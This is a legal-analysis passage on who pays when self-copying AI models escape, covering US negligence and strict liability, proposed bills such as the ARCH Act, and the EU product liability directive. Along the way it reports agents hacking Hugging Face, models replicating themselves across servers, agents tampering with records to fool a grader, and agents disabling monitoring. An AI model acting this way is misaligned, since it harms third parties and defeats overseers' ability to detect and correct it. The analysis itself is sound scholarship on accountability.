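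Shavell also identified a drawback, which is that full compensation gives victims less reason to limit the risks they expose themselves to. A hospital that expected to recover every loss would have less reason to keep paper copies of its patients' allergy records. Reducing awards to careless victims deals with part of this problem, but a court is unlikely to ask whether the hospital should have connected so many systems to the internet. For most victims of an escaped copy, the effect is probably small, because they have plenty of other reasons to protect their computers.

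### The ARCH Act

A legislature could declare the activity abnormally dangerous by statute, so that claimants would not have to argue the six factors. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for US states, would do this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it in July 2026. The bill's findings closely follow the common-law test: the potential harm is grave, reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, and a few companies carry on the activity for profit.

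The bill would make a frontier developer liable for catastrophic harm that its model causes, regardless of fault. A frontier developer is one that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, a figure each state could change, and that has a model capable of catastrophic harm. The harm counts as catastrophic if it results in any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
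- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset whose disruption would have a debilitating impact on the state;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months.

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or from the combined operation of one developer's models over twelve months.

Under the ARCH Act, a developer in case A could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. This goes further than California's AB 316, which still allows arguments about foreseeability. But a developer that releases a model's weights, as in case B, would be strictly liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, and only for a limited period.

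The bill's wording may not cover Case A. It designates "the development, training, and release" of a frontier model as abnormally dangerous. A developer whose model escaped before release would argue that it had not carried on the designated activity. The claimant would answer that the next clause covers all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model and does not mention release. The claimant's reading fits the bill's purpose better. A state that wanted to make clear that the bill covers escapes from testing could replace "and" with "or".

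The thresholds matter more, because they exclude most of the escapes considered so far:

| Escape | Harm | Covered by the ARCH Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Stolen credentials and data, rebuilt servers | Almost certainly not |
| Case A, hospital attack | One injured patient, $3 million in restoration costs | No, unless losing this hospital's records counts as a critical infrastructure failure |
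| Case C, bookkeeping agent | A cloud bill and overwritten records | No |
| Smaller harm in the running example | $1 billion, four-fifths of it purely financial | No, unless people or infrastructure also suffer enough harm |
| Larger harm in the running example | $500 billion, with the same proportion financial | Yes |

The limited intrusion at Hugging Face that Virtualization Review (2026) describes falls far below all of the thresholds. The $1 billion harm does not meet them either, because it does not exceed $1 billion and only about $200 million of it is property damage. A federal "kill switch" bill sets much lower emergency triggers of 10 deaths or more than $100 million in economic damage, according to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*.

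The twelve-month period fits badly with copies that persist. Unlike an explosion, a self-copying model may do its damage slowly and in many places. If copies of one model contributed to 60 deaths a year for five years, without injuring many more people or disrupting infrastructure, 300 people would die and none of their families could use the Act.

The Act also leaves a gap for small models. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four machines in Palisade's experiment, has about 27 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so this model's training would reach 10²⁶ calculations only after more than 600 trillion tokens. Its developer, Alibaba, reported using about 36 trillion for its 2025 models. The Act would cover Alibaba for Qwen3.6-27B only if the company had also carried out a much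 larger training run and if Qwen3.6-27B could itself cause a catastrophe.

High thresholds weaken deterrence less than they weaken compensation. Suppose again that one harmful escape in a hundred costs $500 billion and the rest cost $1 billion each. The Act would then exclude 99% of harmful escapes, but the remaining 1% would account for about five-sixths of the expected harm, so a solvent developer would still have a strong reason to prevent those escapes. Victims of the excluded escapes would have to prove negligence, a claim that the Act expressly preserves.

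### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The most prominent bill in Congress on escaped agents would change hacking law instead. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. It would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It is separate from Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes.

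The Hawley–Murphy bill would base liability on fault rather than impose strict liability. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. State attorneys general and the US attorney general could bring cases. Murphy said that executives might go to jail.

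The developer's standard is essentially negligence with criminal penalties. It is easier to prove than the standard Hawley had outlined two days earlier. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned to make AI companies liable for "reckless design", and recklessness normally means knowingly disregarding a risk.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Prosecutors must currently show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the current statute for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagreed in part, arguing that only the first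 company to suffer such an incident could say it had not known what its agents might do. This argument resembles the old rule that a dog's owner is liable once the owner knows the dog is dangerous. But it stretches the word "knowing", because a company can know that its agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that they are breaking into a particular one.

The bill would settle that dispute for developers. In case A, the developer was testing a model it knew could hack, so the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI would have to defend the same decisions as in a negligence claim, including its decision to resume testing on July 7.

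The bill could make a larger difference to damages. The existing Act lets people sue for losses from a violation, including the reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring data. If the new liability used the same remedy, the hospital could claim its $3 million, and Hugging Face its repair costs, without showing that lost data is damaged property. But the existing remedy excludes claims for negligently designed software, so Congress would have to make clear that the exclusion does not protect AI developers. With that change, a fault-based bill would do more for victims of incidents like those of 2026 than the ARCH Act, which would give them nothing.

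Among other proposals in Congress, the CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan would lower the barriers to lawsuits by third parties against AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act does include strict liability, but only for unreasonably dangerous or defective products, as the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. That standard would be difficult to apply to a model that escaped before anyone received it. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, testifying at Hawley's hearing on September 30, urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for AI developers.

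### The case for negligence

Shavell's conclusion about the $600 million project assumed that the developer received all the benefits. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits to other people. Suppose the project also produces research worth $700 million a year to hospitals, competitors and the public, none of whom pay the developer for it. Society would then gain $300 million a year ($600 million + $700 million − $1 billion in harm). Strict liability would still stop the project, because the developer would pay for the $1 billion in harm but receive only $600 million in benefits. Negligence would let it continue. In this example, strict liability gives the better result only if the outside benefits are below $400 million.

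Such benefits are plausible. Anthropic has said that one of its models found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If the software companies fix those flaws, millions of people will be safer, and few of them will pay Anthropic. But the same skill makes an escape dangerous, so the projects with the largest outside benefits may also be among the riskiest.

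Courts deciding negligence claims rarely examine a whole project, so they usually do not measure its benefits to outsiders. A careful developer can continue under negligence whether those benefits are worth $700 million or nothing. The argument for negligence therefore rests on a guess that the benefits are usually large. A government could also pay for valuable research directly and leave developers strictly liable for the harm, although it would have to decide which research to fund. Negligence works better for judging individual precautions, because a jury can count a precaution's disadvantages for outsiders, such as less informative test results, as part of the burden of taking it.

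Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law that would help victims of escapes. First, if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, courts would let the claimant reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. Breaking into a hospital's network would qualify, so a patient harmed by the break-in would not need to identify before trial which precaution the developer had missed. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful. Second, courts would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. If an escaped copy tricked a woman out of her savings, she could then recover them, whereas strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would not cover her loss because it is purely financial.

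These changes would remove much of strict liability's practical advantage for claimants. They would not answer Shavell's argument, because a developer that convinced the jury it had been careful would still pay nothing for the remaining risk and would still run the $600 million project.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI in 2025, is wary of relying on tort law at all, because judges and juries set its standards case by case after the harm. That year he proposed letting developers apply for certification from private bodies that the government would authorize and oversee. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. His concern is strongest in case B, where strict liability would make the publisher of a general-purpose tool liable when a stranger turns it into a worm. Case A involves no customer, so even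 a certified developer would remain liable for a model that escaped from the developer's own test.

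## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and others

Cases B, C and D each involve someone besides the developer, such as a user, a bookkeeping company or a group of strangers, and a court would have to decide who pays. Such disputes may become more common because the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents at all.

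### Who pays in the four cases

The cost could fall on whoever was best able to prevent the escape, whoever profits from the model, or whoever the victims can find and collect from. All three principles place the cost on the developer in case A, but they often place it on different parties in the other cases.

| Case | Best able to prevent the harm | Profits from the model | Can be found and can pay | Likely to owe damages under current US law |
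|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: escape from a test | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, if careless |
| B: user tells an open-weight model to spread | User | Developer, at most indirectly | Developer | User |
| C: extra instances in a client's cloud account | Bookkeeping company, then developer | Both companies | Both companies | Bookkeeping company |
| D: strangers retrain the escaped copy | Developer before the escape, strangers after it | Strangers, if anyone | Developer | Strangers, and possibly the developer |

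The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the best-known case for the prevention principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply should pay for it, because this gives them a reason to prevent it. In case C, the bookkeeping company could have given its agent credentials that did not allow it to start new machines, and the developer could have noticed that one customer's requests had suddenly multiplied. Even in case A, the company that rented out the server might share responsibility. It had no reason to suspect anything at first, but it could switch the server off once warned, and ignoring the warning might be negligent.

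The profit principle is partly about fairness, since a company that keeps the gains from a risky activity should also bear the losses from it. It gives little guidance in case B, where the developer may have given the model away and the worm may not make money for anyone.

Making the richest available party pay helps victims, but it does not improve safety if that party could not have prevented the harm. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, uses this approach as a fallback. If the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer may have to pay what the developer would have owed. The court must release the deployer if the developer is in the case and can pay, unless the deployer substantially modified or intentionally misused the product. A bookkeeping company that deploys a model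 could not make the model safer, but this rule would give it a reason to buy from a developer with enough assets and insurance.

According to PYMNTS, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals use their products, provided that the developers publish key design specifications and a model card, a document describing the model. This protection makes sense for software that drafts a tax return for an accountant to check, but less sense for an agent that can start dozens of instances before the accountant looks at the screen.

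### Splitting an award

Suppose an agent escapes from a small deployer's systems and injures several people. A jury sets damages at $10 million and finds the deployer 70% responsible and the developer 30%. The deployer is bankrupt and pays nothing.

Under *joint and several liability*, the victims can collect the full amount from either defendant. The developer pays $10 million and acquires a right of *contribution*, a claim against the deployer for the $7 million it paid beyond its own share. It cannot collect on this claim here, so it bears the $7 million loss. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victims receive $3 million and bear the loss themselves.

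California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, and several liability to other losses, such as pain. If a developer were 30% at fault and $4 million of a $10 million award were for pain, the developer would owe $6 million + 30% × $4 million = $7.2 million.

Joint and several liability gives a developer a reason to refuse customers who are careless or have no money. It may also lead the developer to refuse careful small companies, because the developer cannot easily tell them from careless ones.

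The two companies may have agreed in advance to a different split through an *indemnity clause*, a promise to cover someone else's liability. If the deployer had been solvent and had promised to indemnify the developer, the deployer would have ended up paying all $10 million. The clause would not stop the victims from suing the developer, and it would be useless to the developer if the deployer went bankrupt.

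The Future of Life Institute (2026) objects that developers use indemnity contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. The usual economic defense of indemnities is that two businesses can bargain to put each risk on whichever of them can control it at lower cost. This defense is reasonable when the risk comes from the credentials a deployer gives its agent, but weak when the flaw is in weights the deployer cannot inspect and the developer's terms are not negotiable.

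### The ARCH Act's chain of development

The ARCH Act places its strict liability on the frontier developers whose work on the model, or on an earlier model it came from, contributed to the harm. The Future of Life Institute calls this group the *chain of development*. It can include the developer of the original model, a developer that substantially fine-tuned it and a developer that released the weights. It excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote for any reasonable jury to call it a proximate cause. Everyone in the chain is jointly and severally liable, and a developer that pays can seek contribution from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm.

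Only frontier developers can be part of the chain. The strangers in case D almost certainly never carried out a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, so they would owe nothing under the Act even if the police found them. The company that lost the weights would owe the full amount unless its part was too remote. Victims could still sue the strangers under ordinary law.

A developer that releases weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of the release, including those caused by models that other people derive from its own. In case B, the developer could therefore owe damages even though a user told the model to spread. The Act sets no foreseeability requirement or five-year limit for weights that escape. A developer that loses a model therefore faces wider and longer liability than one that publishes the same model, although nobody can recall the weights in either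 case. The difference encourages good security, but it could also tempt a developer that had lost a model to publish it and then blame later harm on a published copy.

The ARCH Act exempts deployers, resellers, cloud companies, ordinary users and universities, as long as they are independent of the developers in the chain. Lawyers call this approach *channeling*, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) includes it among the principles that might carry over to cross-border AI harms. The international nuclear conventions go further by making the plant's operator liable and generally protecting its suppliers from all claims by victims, whereas the Act preserves every other claim against the parties it exempts.

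The main objection to the exemption is that deployers control much of the risk. They choose an agent's credentials and are best placed to monitor it daily. If the developer will pay for any catastrophe, a deployer can save money by granting broad permissions and skipping monitoring.

Ordinary negligence law still applies, so victims could sue a deployer that carelessly gave its agent an administrator's password. But victims who can recover everything from a rich developer without proving fault have little reason to prove the deployer's carelessness as well. The pressure on deployers to be careful would have to come from developers seeking contribution from them, and the Act's contribution clause mentions only other developers.

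General state law might fill the gap. In *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart* (1978), a shopping cart injured a customer, and California's Supreme Court allowed the negligent supermarket and the cart's strictly liable maker to divide the loss by their shares of responsibility. A sentence in the Act confirming that developers can recover from negligent deployers would answer most of the objection.

The Act also voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify or defend a frontier developer against liability under the Act. Without this rule, developers could use contracts to shift their liability to deployers, whom the Act exempts. Read literally, the rule would also void a developer's liability insurance, because insurers are not frontier developers and they promise to indemnify and defend the developer. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and an exception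 for insurers would fix it. Developers could still raise their prices to cover the risk, spreading the cost across all their customers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion model bill covering defective AI models, treats deployers in nearly the opposite way. It would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable to the extent that each one's conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A deployer that left its agent unmonitored could then face claims directly from victims.

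### Showing whose copy it was

None of these rules helps a victim who cannot show where the copy came from. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the July 2026 intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own models. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after Hugging Face contained the attack. A hospital without Hugging Face's expertise would find it much harder to trace an attacking system if its developer had not come forward.

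The best evidence of which model copied itself is a copy of its weights on a machine that investigators can examine. They can compute a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hashes of published models. A match identifies the exact release. Retraining or compressing the model changes the hash, but the weights usually stay close enough to the original's for an expert to recognize the relationship. If the original is a closed model, the expert also needs the developer's files, which a court would probably have to order it to disclose.

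The model whose weights are found on a victim's machine is not always the one that attacked it. Someone who examined only the servers that Claude Opus 4.6 broke into in Palisade's tests would find a Qwen model and might blame Qwen's developer, Alibaba, instead of Anthropic.

If investigators find no weights, they have to rely on records. An agent that sends requests to a closed model leaves entries in the developer's logs under a customer's account, so case C should be easy to trace. A copy on a rented server may leave payment and login records with the hosting company. The style of an agent's messages is much weaker evidence, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote.

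The victim may need to identify the release as well as the developer, because a developer may have known by its March release about a danger it had not discovered in January. For published weights, the ARCH Act's five-year period also runs from the release date.

The developer holds most of the useful records. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, personally asked OpenAI for redacted traces of what its agents had done. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general sent a letter directing the company to keep everything related to the intrusion. Even an honest developer's records may have gaps. Lopez notes that the agents tried to tamper with their own records to fool an automated grader. According to Boone's account of California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside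 the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after a model's deployment or release. If a developer could not produce these records, the court could assume that they would have been unfavorable to the developer. The bill allows this assumption only on questions relevant to whether the model was defective, such as how well the developer had tested it, so a court could not infer from missing logs alone that the escaped copy belonged to that developer. A developer in case A could also argue that the duty to keep records never began, because it had neither deployed nor released the model.

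Other proposals would identify agents in advance. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted agents, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026). CyberScoop describes Senate legislation that would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity. These measures would help a client in case C. An escaped copy would have no reason to register, but websites could make it harder for the copy to operate by admitting only registered agents.

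Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law needs only limited changes to deal with AI agents, partly because courts already handle uncertain causation in medical malpractice cases. This comparison helps when the parties disagree about whether better containment would have prevented an escape, but not when no one knows where a copy came from, since a patient normally knows which hospital treated her.

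### Stolen and altered weights

In case D, the developer will argue that the strangers' retraining was a superseding cause. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI warned in a statement to the Senate that existing law may accept this kind of argument and is unclear about what companies must do to secure their models.

As in the *Dorset Yacht* case, the argument is weaker if theft was the danger that good precautions should have prevented. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a construction crew left a bulldozer unlocked overnight. Some young men started it, could not work out how to stop it and abandoned it while it was still moving, and it ran through a house. The California Supreme Court held that the bulldozer's owners could be liable, because such machines attracted curious people and could do great damage once out of control. A developer that left a powerful model poorly guarded would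 be in a similar position, though in case D the strangers acted far more deliberately and the harm came years later.

Liability would also depend heavily on what the strangers changed. If they only removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, its ability to break into a hospital's systems came from the developer. If they trained it to attack a kind of medical device its original training had not covered, they created much of the danger themselves. The developer would have a weaker argument than in either case if the copy retrained itself, because no other person would have acted between the developer's carelessness and the harm.

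EU product liability law has its own rules on substantial modification. In the United States, the Senate bill would relieve a developer of strict liability only if a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill would require the developer to prove both that someone had substantially altered the model and that the alteration proximately caused the harm. An alteration would not count if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make it possible. This exclusion would matter in case B, since people routinely strip the safeguards from open-weight models.

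### When the origin is unknown

California allows an exception to the rule that a claimant must identify who harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued over cancer that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and she could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. The state's Supreme Court held that she could sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. If the companies she sued had held 40%, 30% and 20% of the market and her damages were $1 million, they would owe $400,000, $300,000 and $200,000, and she would not recover the remaining $100,000.

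This *market-share liability* works poorly for harm caused by escaped copies. The pills were interchangeable, so a company that sold 30% of them probably caused about 30% of the injuries. AI models differ in their ability to copy themselves and in how well their developers guard them. A company with 40% of the market may never have had a copy escape. One escape could also cause all of the harm, and then most of the companies paying for it would have injured nobody. New York's highest court rejected market-share liability for handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) for similar reasons, noting that guns were not identical and that manufacturers' sales practices created different levels of risk.

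Courts cannot divide damages by market share among the users of an open-weight model, because users have no market shares. Copies of a single release are as interchangeable as the DES pills for which some courts adopted that approach, but here the victim already knows who developed the model and is trying to identify the user who set it loose.

An older California case, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), is more promising. Two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose shot hit him, so the court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. Suppose two developers each carelessly let a model escape in the same month, and a copy of one of the models then attacked the hospital. A court could hold both developers liable unless one proved that its model's copy did not carry out the attack. This approach would work only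 if investigators could narrow the suspects to a few developers, all of whom had been careless.

### Agents with no owner

Lopez imagines a self-funding agent called Lucy that runs on a rented server and starts in an AI company's laboratory or on a teenager's laptop. He argues that corporate liability cannot deal with Lucy because it no longer belongs to anyone.

Lucy may have no owner today, but someone trained its model and someone launched it. Under negligence law, a person who carelessly creates a danger can be liable for it even after losing control of it. Liability does not require ownership. The officers in *Dorset Yacht*, for example, did not own the boys who escaped from them. If Lucy came from a laboratory that had failed to contain it, the laboratory could owe damages for the same reasons as the developer in case A. If a teenager launched it, the teenager could be liable too, but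 probably could not pay.

Lopez argues more persuasively that investigators may be unable to determine where such an agent came from. This argument depends on missing evidence, which better records or recovered weights could sometimes supply. Liability can also fail when the origin is known, either because the developer published the model with reasonable care or because a court decides that later alterations broke the chain of causation.

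A victim who cannot find any responsible person might still seek compensation from Lucy's money. Courts can hear cases against property whose owner is unknown, and Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) as an example. They explain that such a case only lets the court decide who gets the casks, without making the casks responsible for anything. A court could in principle award Lucy's funds to its victims, but it would need someone able to freeze or transfer them, and an agent that only writes fractal poetry may have little money.

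## EU product liability for software that keeps learning

An injured patient might also sue under product liability, which new EU rules extend to software from December 9, 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm their defective products cause to people, however carefully the manufacturers worked. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product.

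The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The original wording, "after 9 December", left products released on that day under neither directive, until the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date. It is less clear which directive covers a model released in 2026 that people still download in 2027. EU product law usually dates the individual item rather than the design, which would bring the later downloads under the new rules, but that approach was made for physical goods.

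A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by December 9. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had shown no public progress. Germany's parliament passed its act on October 8, while Austria still had only a ministry draft on December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a victim cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Courts there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay.

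### Weights and source code

Under the EU's product liability directive, software is a product whether customers download it or use it online, and its developer is the manufacturer. The directive's recitals, which explain the binding articles that follow, exclude "the mere source code of software" because they class it as information, like the text of an e-book. The publisher of an open-weight model could argue that weights are information too, since a file of numbers does nothing until another program loads it.

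That argument looks weak. Programmers read and edit source code, whereas computers run the weights, and the recitals justify covering software on the ground that it can cause damage when it runs. But the recitals refer to AI systems, not models, so a court will probably have to settle the point.

In case C, the bookkeeping company is the manufacturer of the agent, and the model is one of its components. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either the bookkeeping company or the model's manufacturer.

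### Escape before release

A manufacturer is not liable under the directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service. *Placing on the market* means supplying the product in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even for free. *Putting into service* means using the product in the EU for the first time in the course of business, when it has not already been placed on the market. The developer in case A was still testing its model and had not supplied it to anyone, so it would probably win on this ground.

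The recitals give the example of a product that another person takes out of the manufacturing process against the maker's will. The binding article does not depend on how the product got out. This counts against a claimant who objects that in case A no person took the model, because it left by itself.

An older ruling also helps the developer, though less completely. In *Veedfald* (2001), a defective fluid ruined a donor kidney before a transplant. The Danish authority that ran the hospital had made the fluid itself and never sold it. The EU's Court of Justice held that the authority had still put the fluid into circulation, as the 1985 directive required, by using it to treat a patient. But the court accepted that the directive did not cover a product used against the producer's intentions, for example before it was finished, and case A fits that description well.

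The claimant's best reply is that the developer was already using the model. AI companies commonly let staff use a model before its release, and the directive counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. If a programmer in the company's Dublin office used the model for ordinary work in May, that may have put it into service, and the directive would then cover an escape in June. If only staff in California had used it, there would have been no first use in the EU. The patient's claim could therefore depend on which office had access, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model was or where she was hurt.

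Case D begins with the same escape, so the company that lost the weights has the same defense years later. The strangers who retrained the model could count as manufacturers of the altered version, but only if they supplied it or used it in the EU in the course of business. People who share a stolen model for free and for no commercial reason would not qualify. So a victim in case D may have no claim under the directive against anyone, even if the police identify everyone involved.

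### When software is defective

The rest of the directive matters for released models. Suppose a developer starts selling access to a closed model in the EU in January 2027. In June, a copy of the weights escapes from the servers that handle customers' requests. The copy retrains itself in September. In December, it wipes a hospital's records, and a patient suffers a severe reaction.

The patient must prove that the model was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She need not have bought or used the model. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or the public at large is entitled to expect. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements, and the effect of other connected products and of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. According to the recitals,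 a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes.

The weights of most current models stay fixed after release, but the agent built around them can change by keeping notes between tasks or writing itself new tools. The phrase "acquire new features" seems broad enough to cover such changes. A copy that retrains itself is learning in the ordinary sense of the word.

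A court seems very unlikely to find that the public should expect a commercial model to install itself on strangers' machines. A warning in the developer's documentation would not change that, because under the recitals a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing its possible side effects. The developer also could not defend itself by showing that it took every precaution that other companies take.

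The difference from negligence may be smaller in practice. In design defect cases, German courts have often asked whether a safer design was technically possible at a reasonable cost. If they do the same for AI models, something like the Hand formula will apply again, and the patient will need experts to describe a model that would not have escaped.

### Disclosure and presumptions

Once the patient has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. The developer can ask for trade secret protections, such as restricted hearings or redacted transcripts.

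This is a considerable change in many European countries, where litigants have had few ways to obtain the other side's files. But the duty covers only the parties to the case. The patient would have to rely on other national rules to get login and payment records from the company that rented out the server, and those records may be needed to show whose copy it was.

Courts must presume that a product was defective in three situations:

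- the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence it should;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Case C looks like an obvious malfunction. The client asked for its books to be balanced, and the system created dozens of new instances that the client had not requested. Anyone can see that something went wrong without understanding the model. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

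A further presumption deals with complexity. Even after disclosure, a claimant may face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or causation. The court must then presume whichever is in doubt if she shows that it is likely. The recitals list machine learning as an example of complex technology, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden plan wording that claimants may find easier to satisfy. This could conflict with the directive, which generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

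The change to "likely" is substantial in Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, although the word may sound like the ordinary test in American civil courts. The patient also has to link her injury only to the defect in the model, not to a particular precaution that the developer skipped, as she would in negligence.

The developer can try to rebut every one of these presumptions, and none of them identifies the manufacturer.

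### Copies that change themselves

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at release, for example because the owner later damaged the product. But a manufacturer may keep changing software for years after release, so the directive withdraws this defense if the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control: software (including updates), a connected digital service, a missing safety update, or a substantial modification.

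A manufacturer has *control*, in the legal sense, if it can supply updates, or if it makes, authorizes or consents to the change in question. The developer of a closed model can alter the model at any time, so it had control from January to June and would be responsible for any defect it introduced in, say, March.

The escaped copy is different because the developer could no longer send it updates from June and never agreed to the September retraining. The recitals treat machine-learning algorithms as a possible source of later defects, but only while the software is within the manufacturer's control. On the natural reading, that control ended when the copy escaped.

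The patient can still win by arguing that the defect predates the retraining. A model that can escape and rewrite itself was unsafe in June and probably in January, and that defect led to the December attack. A car maker likewise remains responsible for a faulty handbrake after the car leaves the factory. The developer would have to prove that the dangerous feature probably arose in September. That might be possible if investigators recovered both versions of the weights and only the later one attacked hospitals in tests.

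The directive's rules on substantial modification fit self-copying AI systems badly. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. The modified product legally counts as new, and whoever modified it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplied it becomes its manufacturer. The recitals extend the idea to changes caused by an AI system's continuous learning. But if a copy has retrained itself outside anybody's control, no person has modified it, so the new product has no manufacturer.

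Because this test refers to the risk assessment, the September change would not be substantial if the developer had written in January that an escaped copy might retrain itself to attack computers. The copy would then remain the developer's original product. A developer might therefore see an advantage in leaving self-modification out of the assessment, but this would offer little protection, because the patient could still argue that the model was defective from the start.

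### The development-risk defense

Even if the model was defective in January, the developer can rely on the *development-risk defense* if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so it does not matter what this company knew or what its competitors usually checked.

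Accessibility was central to *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), in which the Court of Justice interpreted the same defense in the 1985 directive. The court's advocate general, who advises the judges, contrasted research that circulates internationally with a study published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a manufacturer could hardly be expected to find. Most research on AI models that copy themselves is in English and free to read online.

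The relevant period runs from release until the product leaves the manufacturer's control, which in the example is January to June 2027. If researchers published a test in April that revealed the model's tendency to escape, the developer could no longer call the defect undiscoverable, but the defense might still succeed if they published it in August. A developer could try to argue that only knowledge at the time of release counts, because the article joins the time of release and the period of control with "or". The recital on the defense refers only to the period of control, although another recital, on member states' power to exclude the defense, repeats the article's wording. The end of control seems the better cutoff, because otherwise a developer could use the defense even when the danger was discovered while it could still fix it.

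Palisade's replication experiment, the worm built by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, and Anthropic's tests on household devices all appeared before the first product that the new directive will cover. A developer releasing a capable agent in 2027 therefore cannot plausibly rely on the defense by claiming that researchers had not yet noticed the possibility of self-copying.

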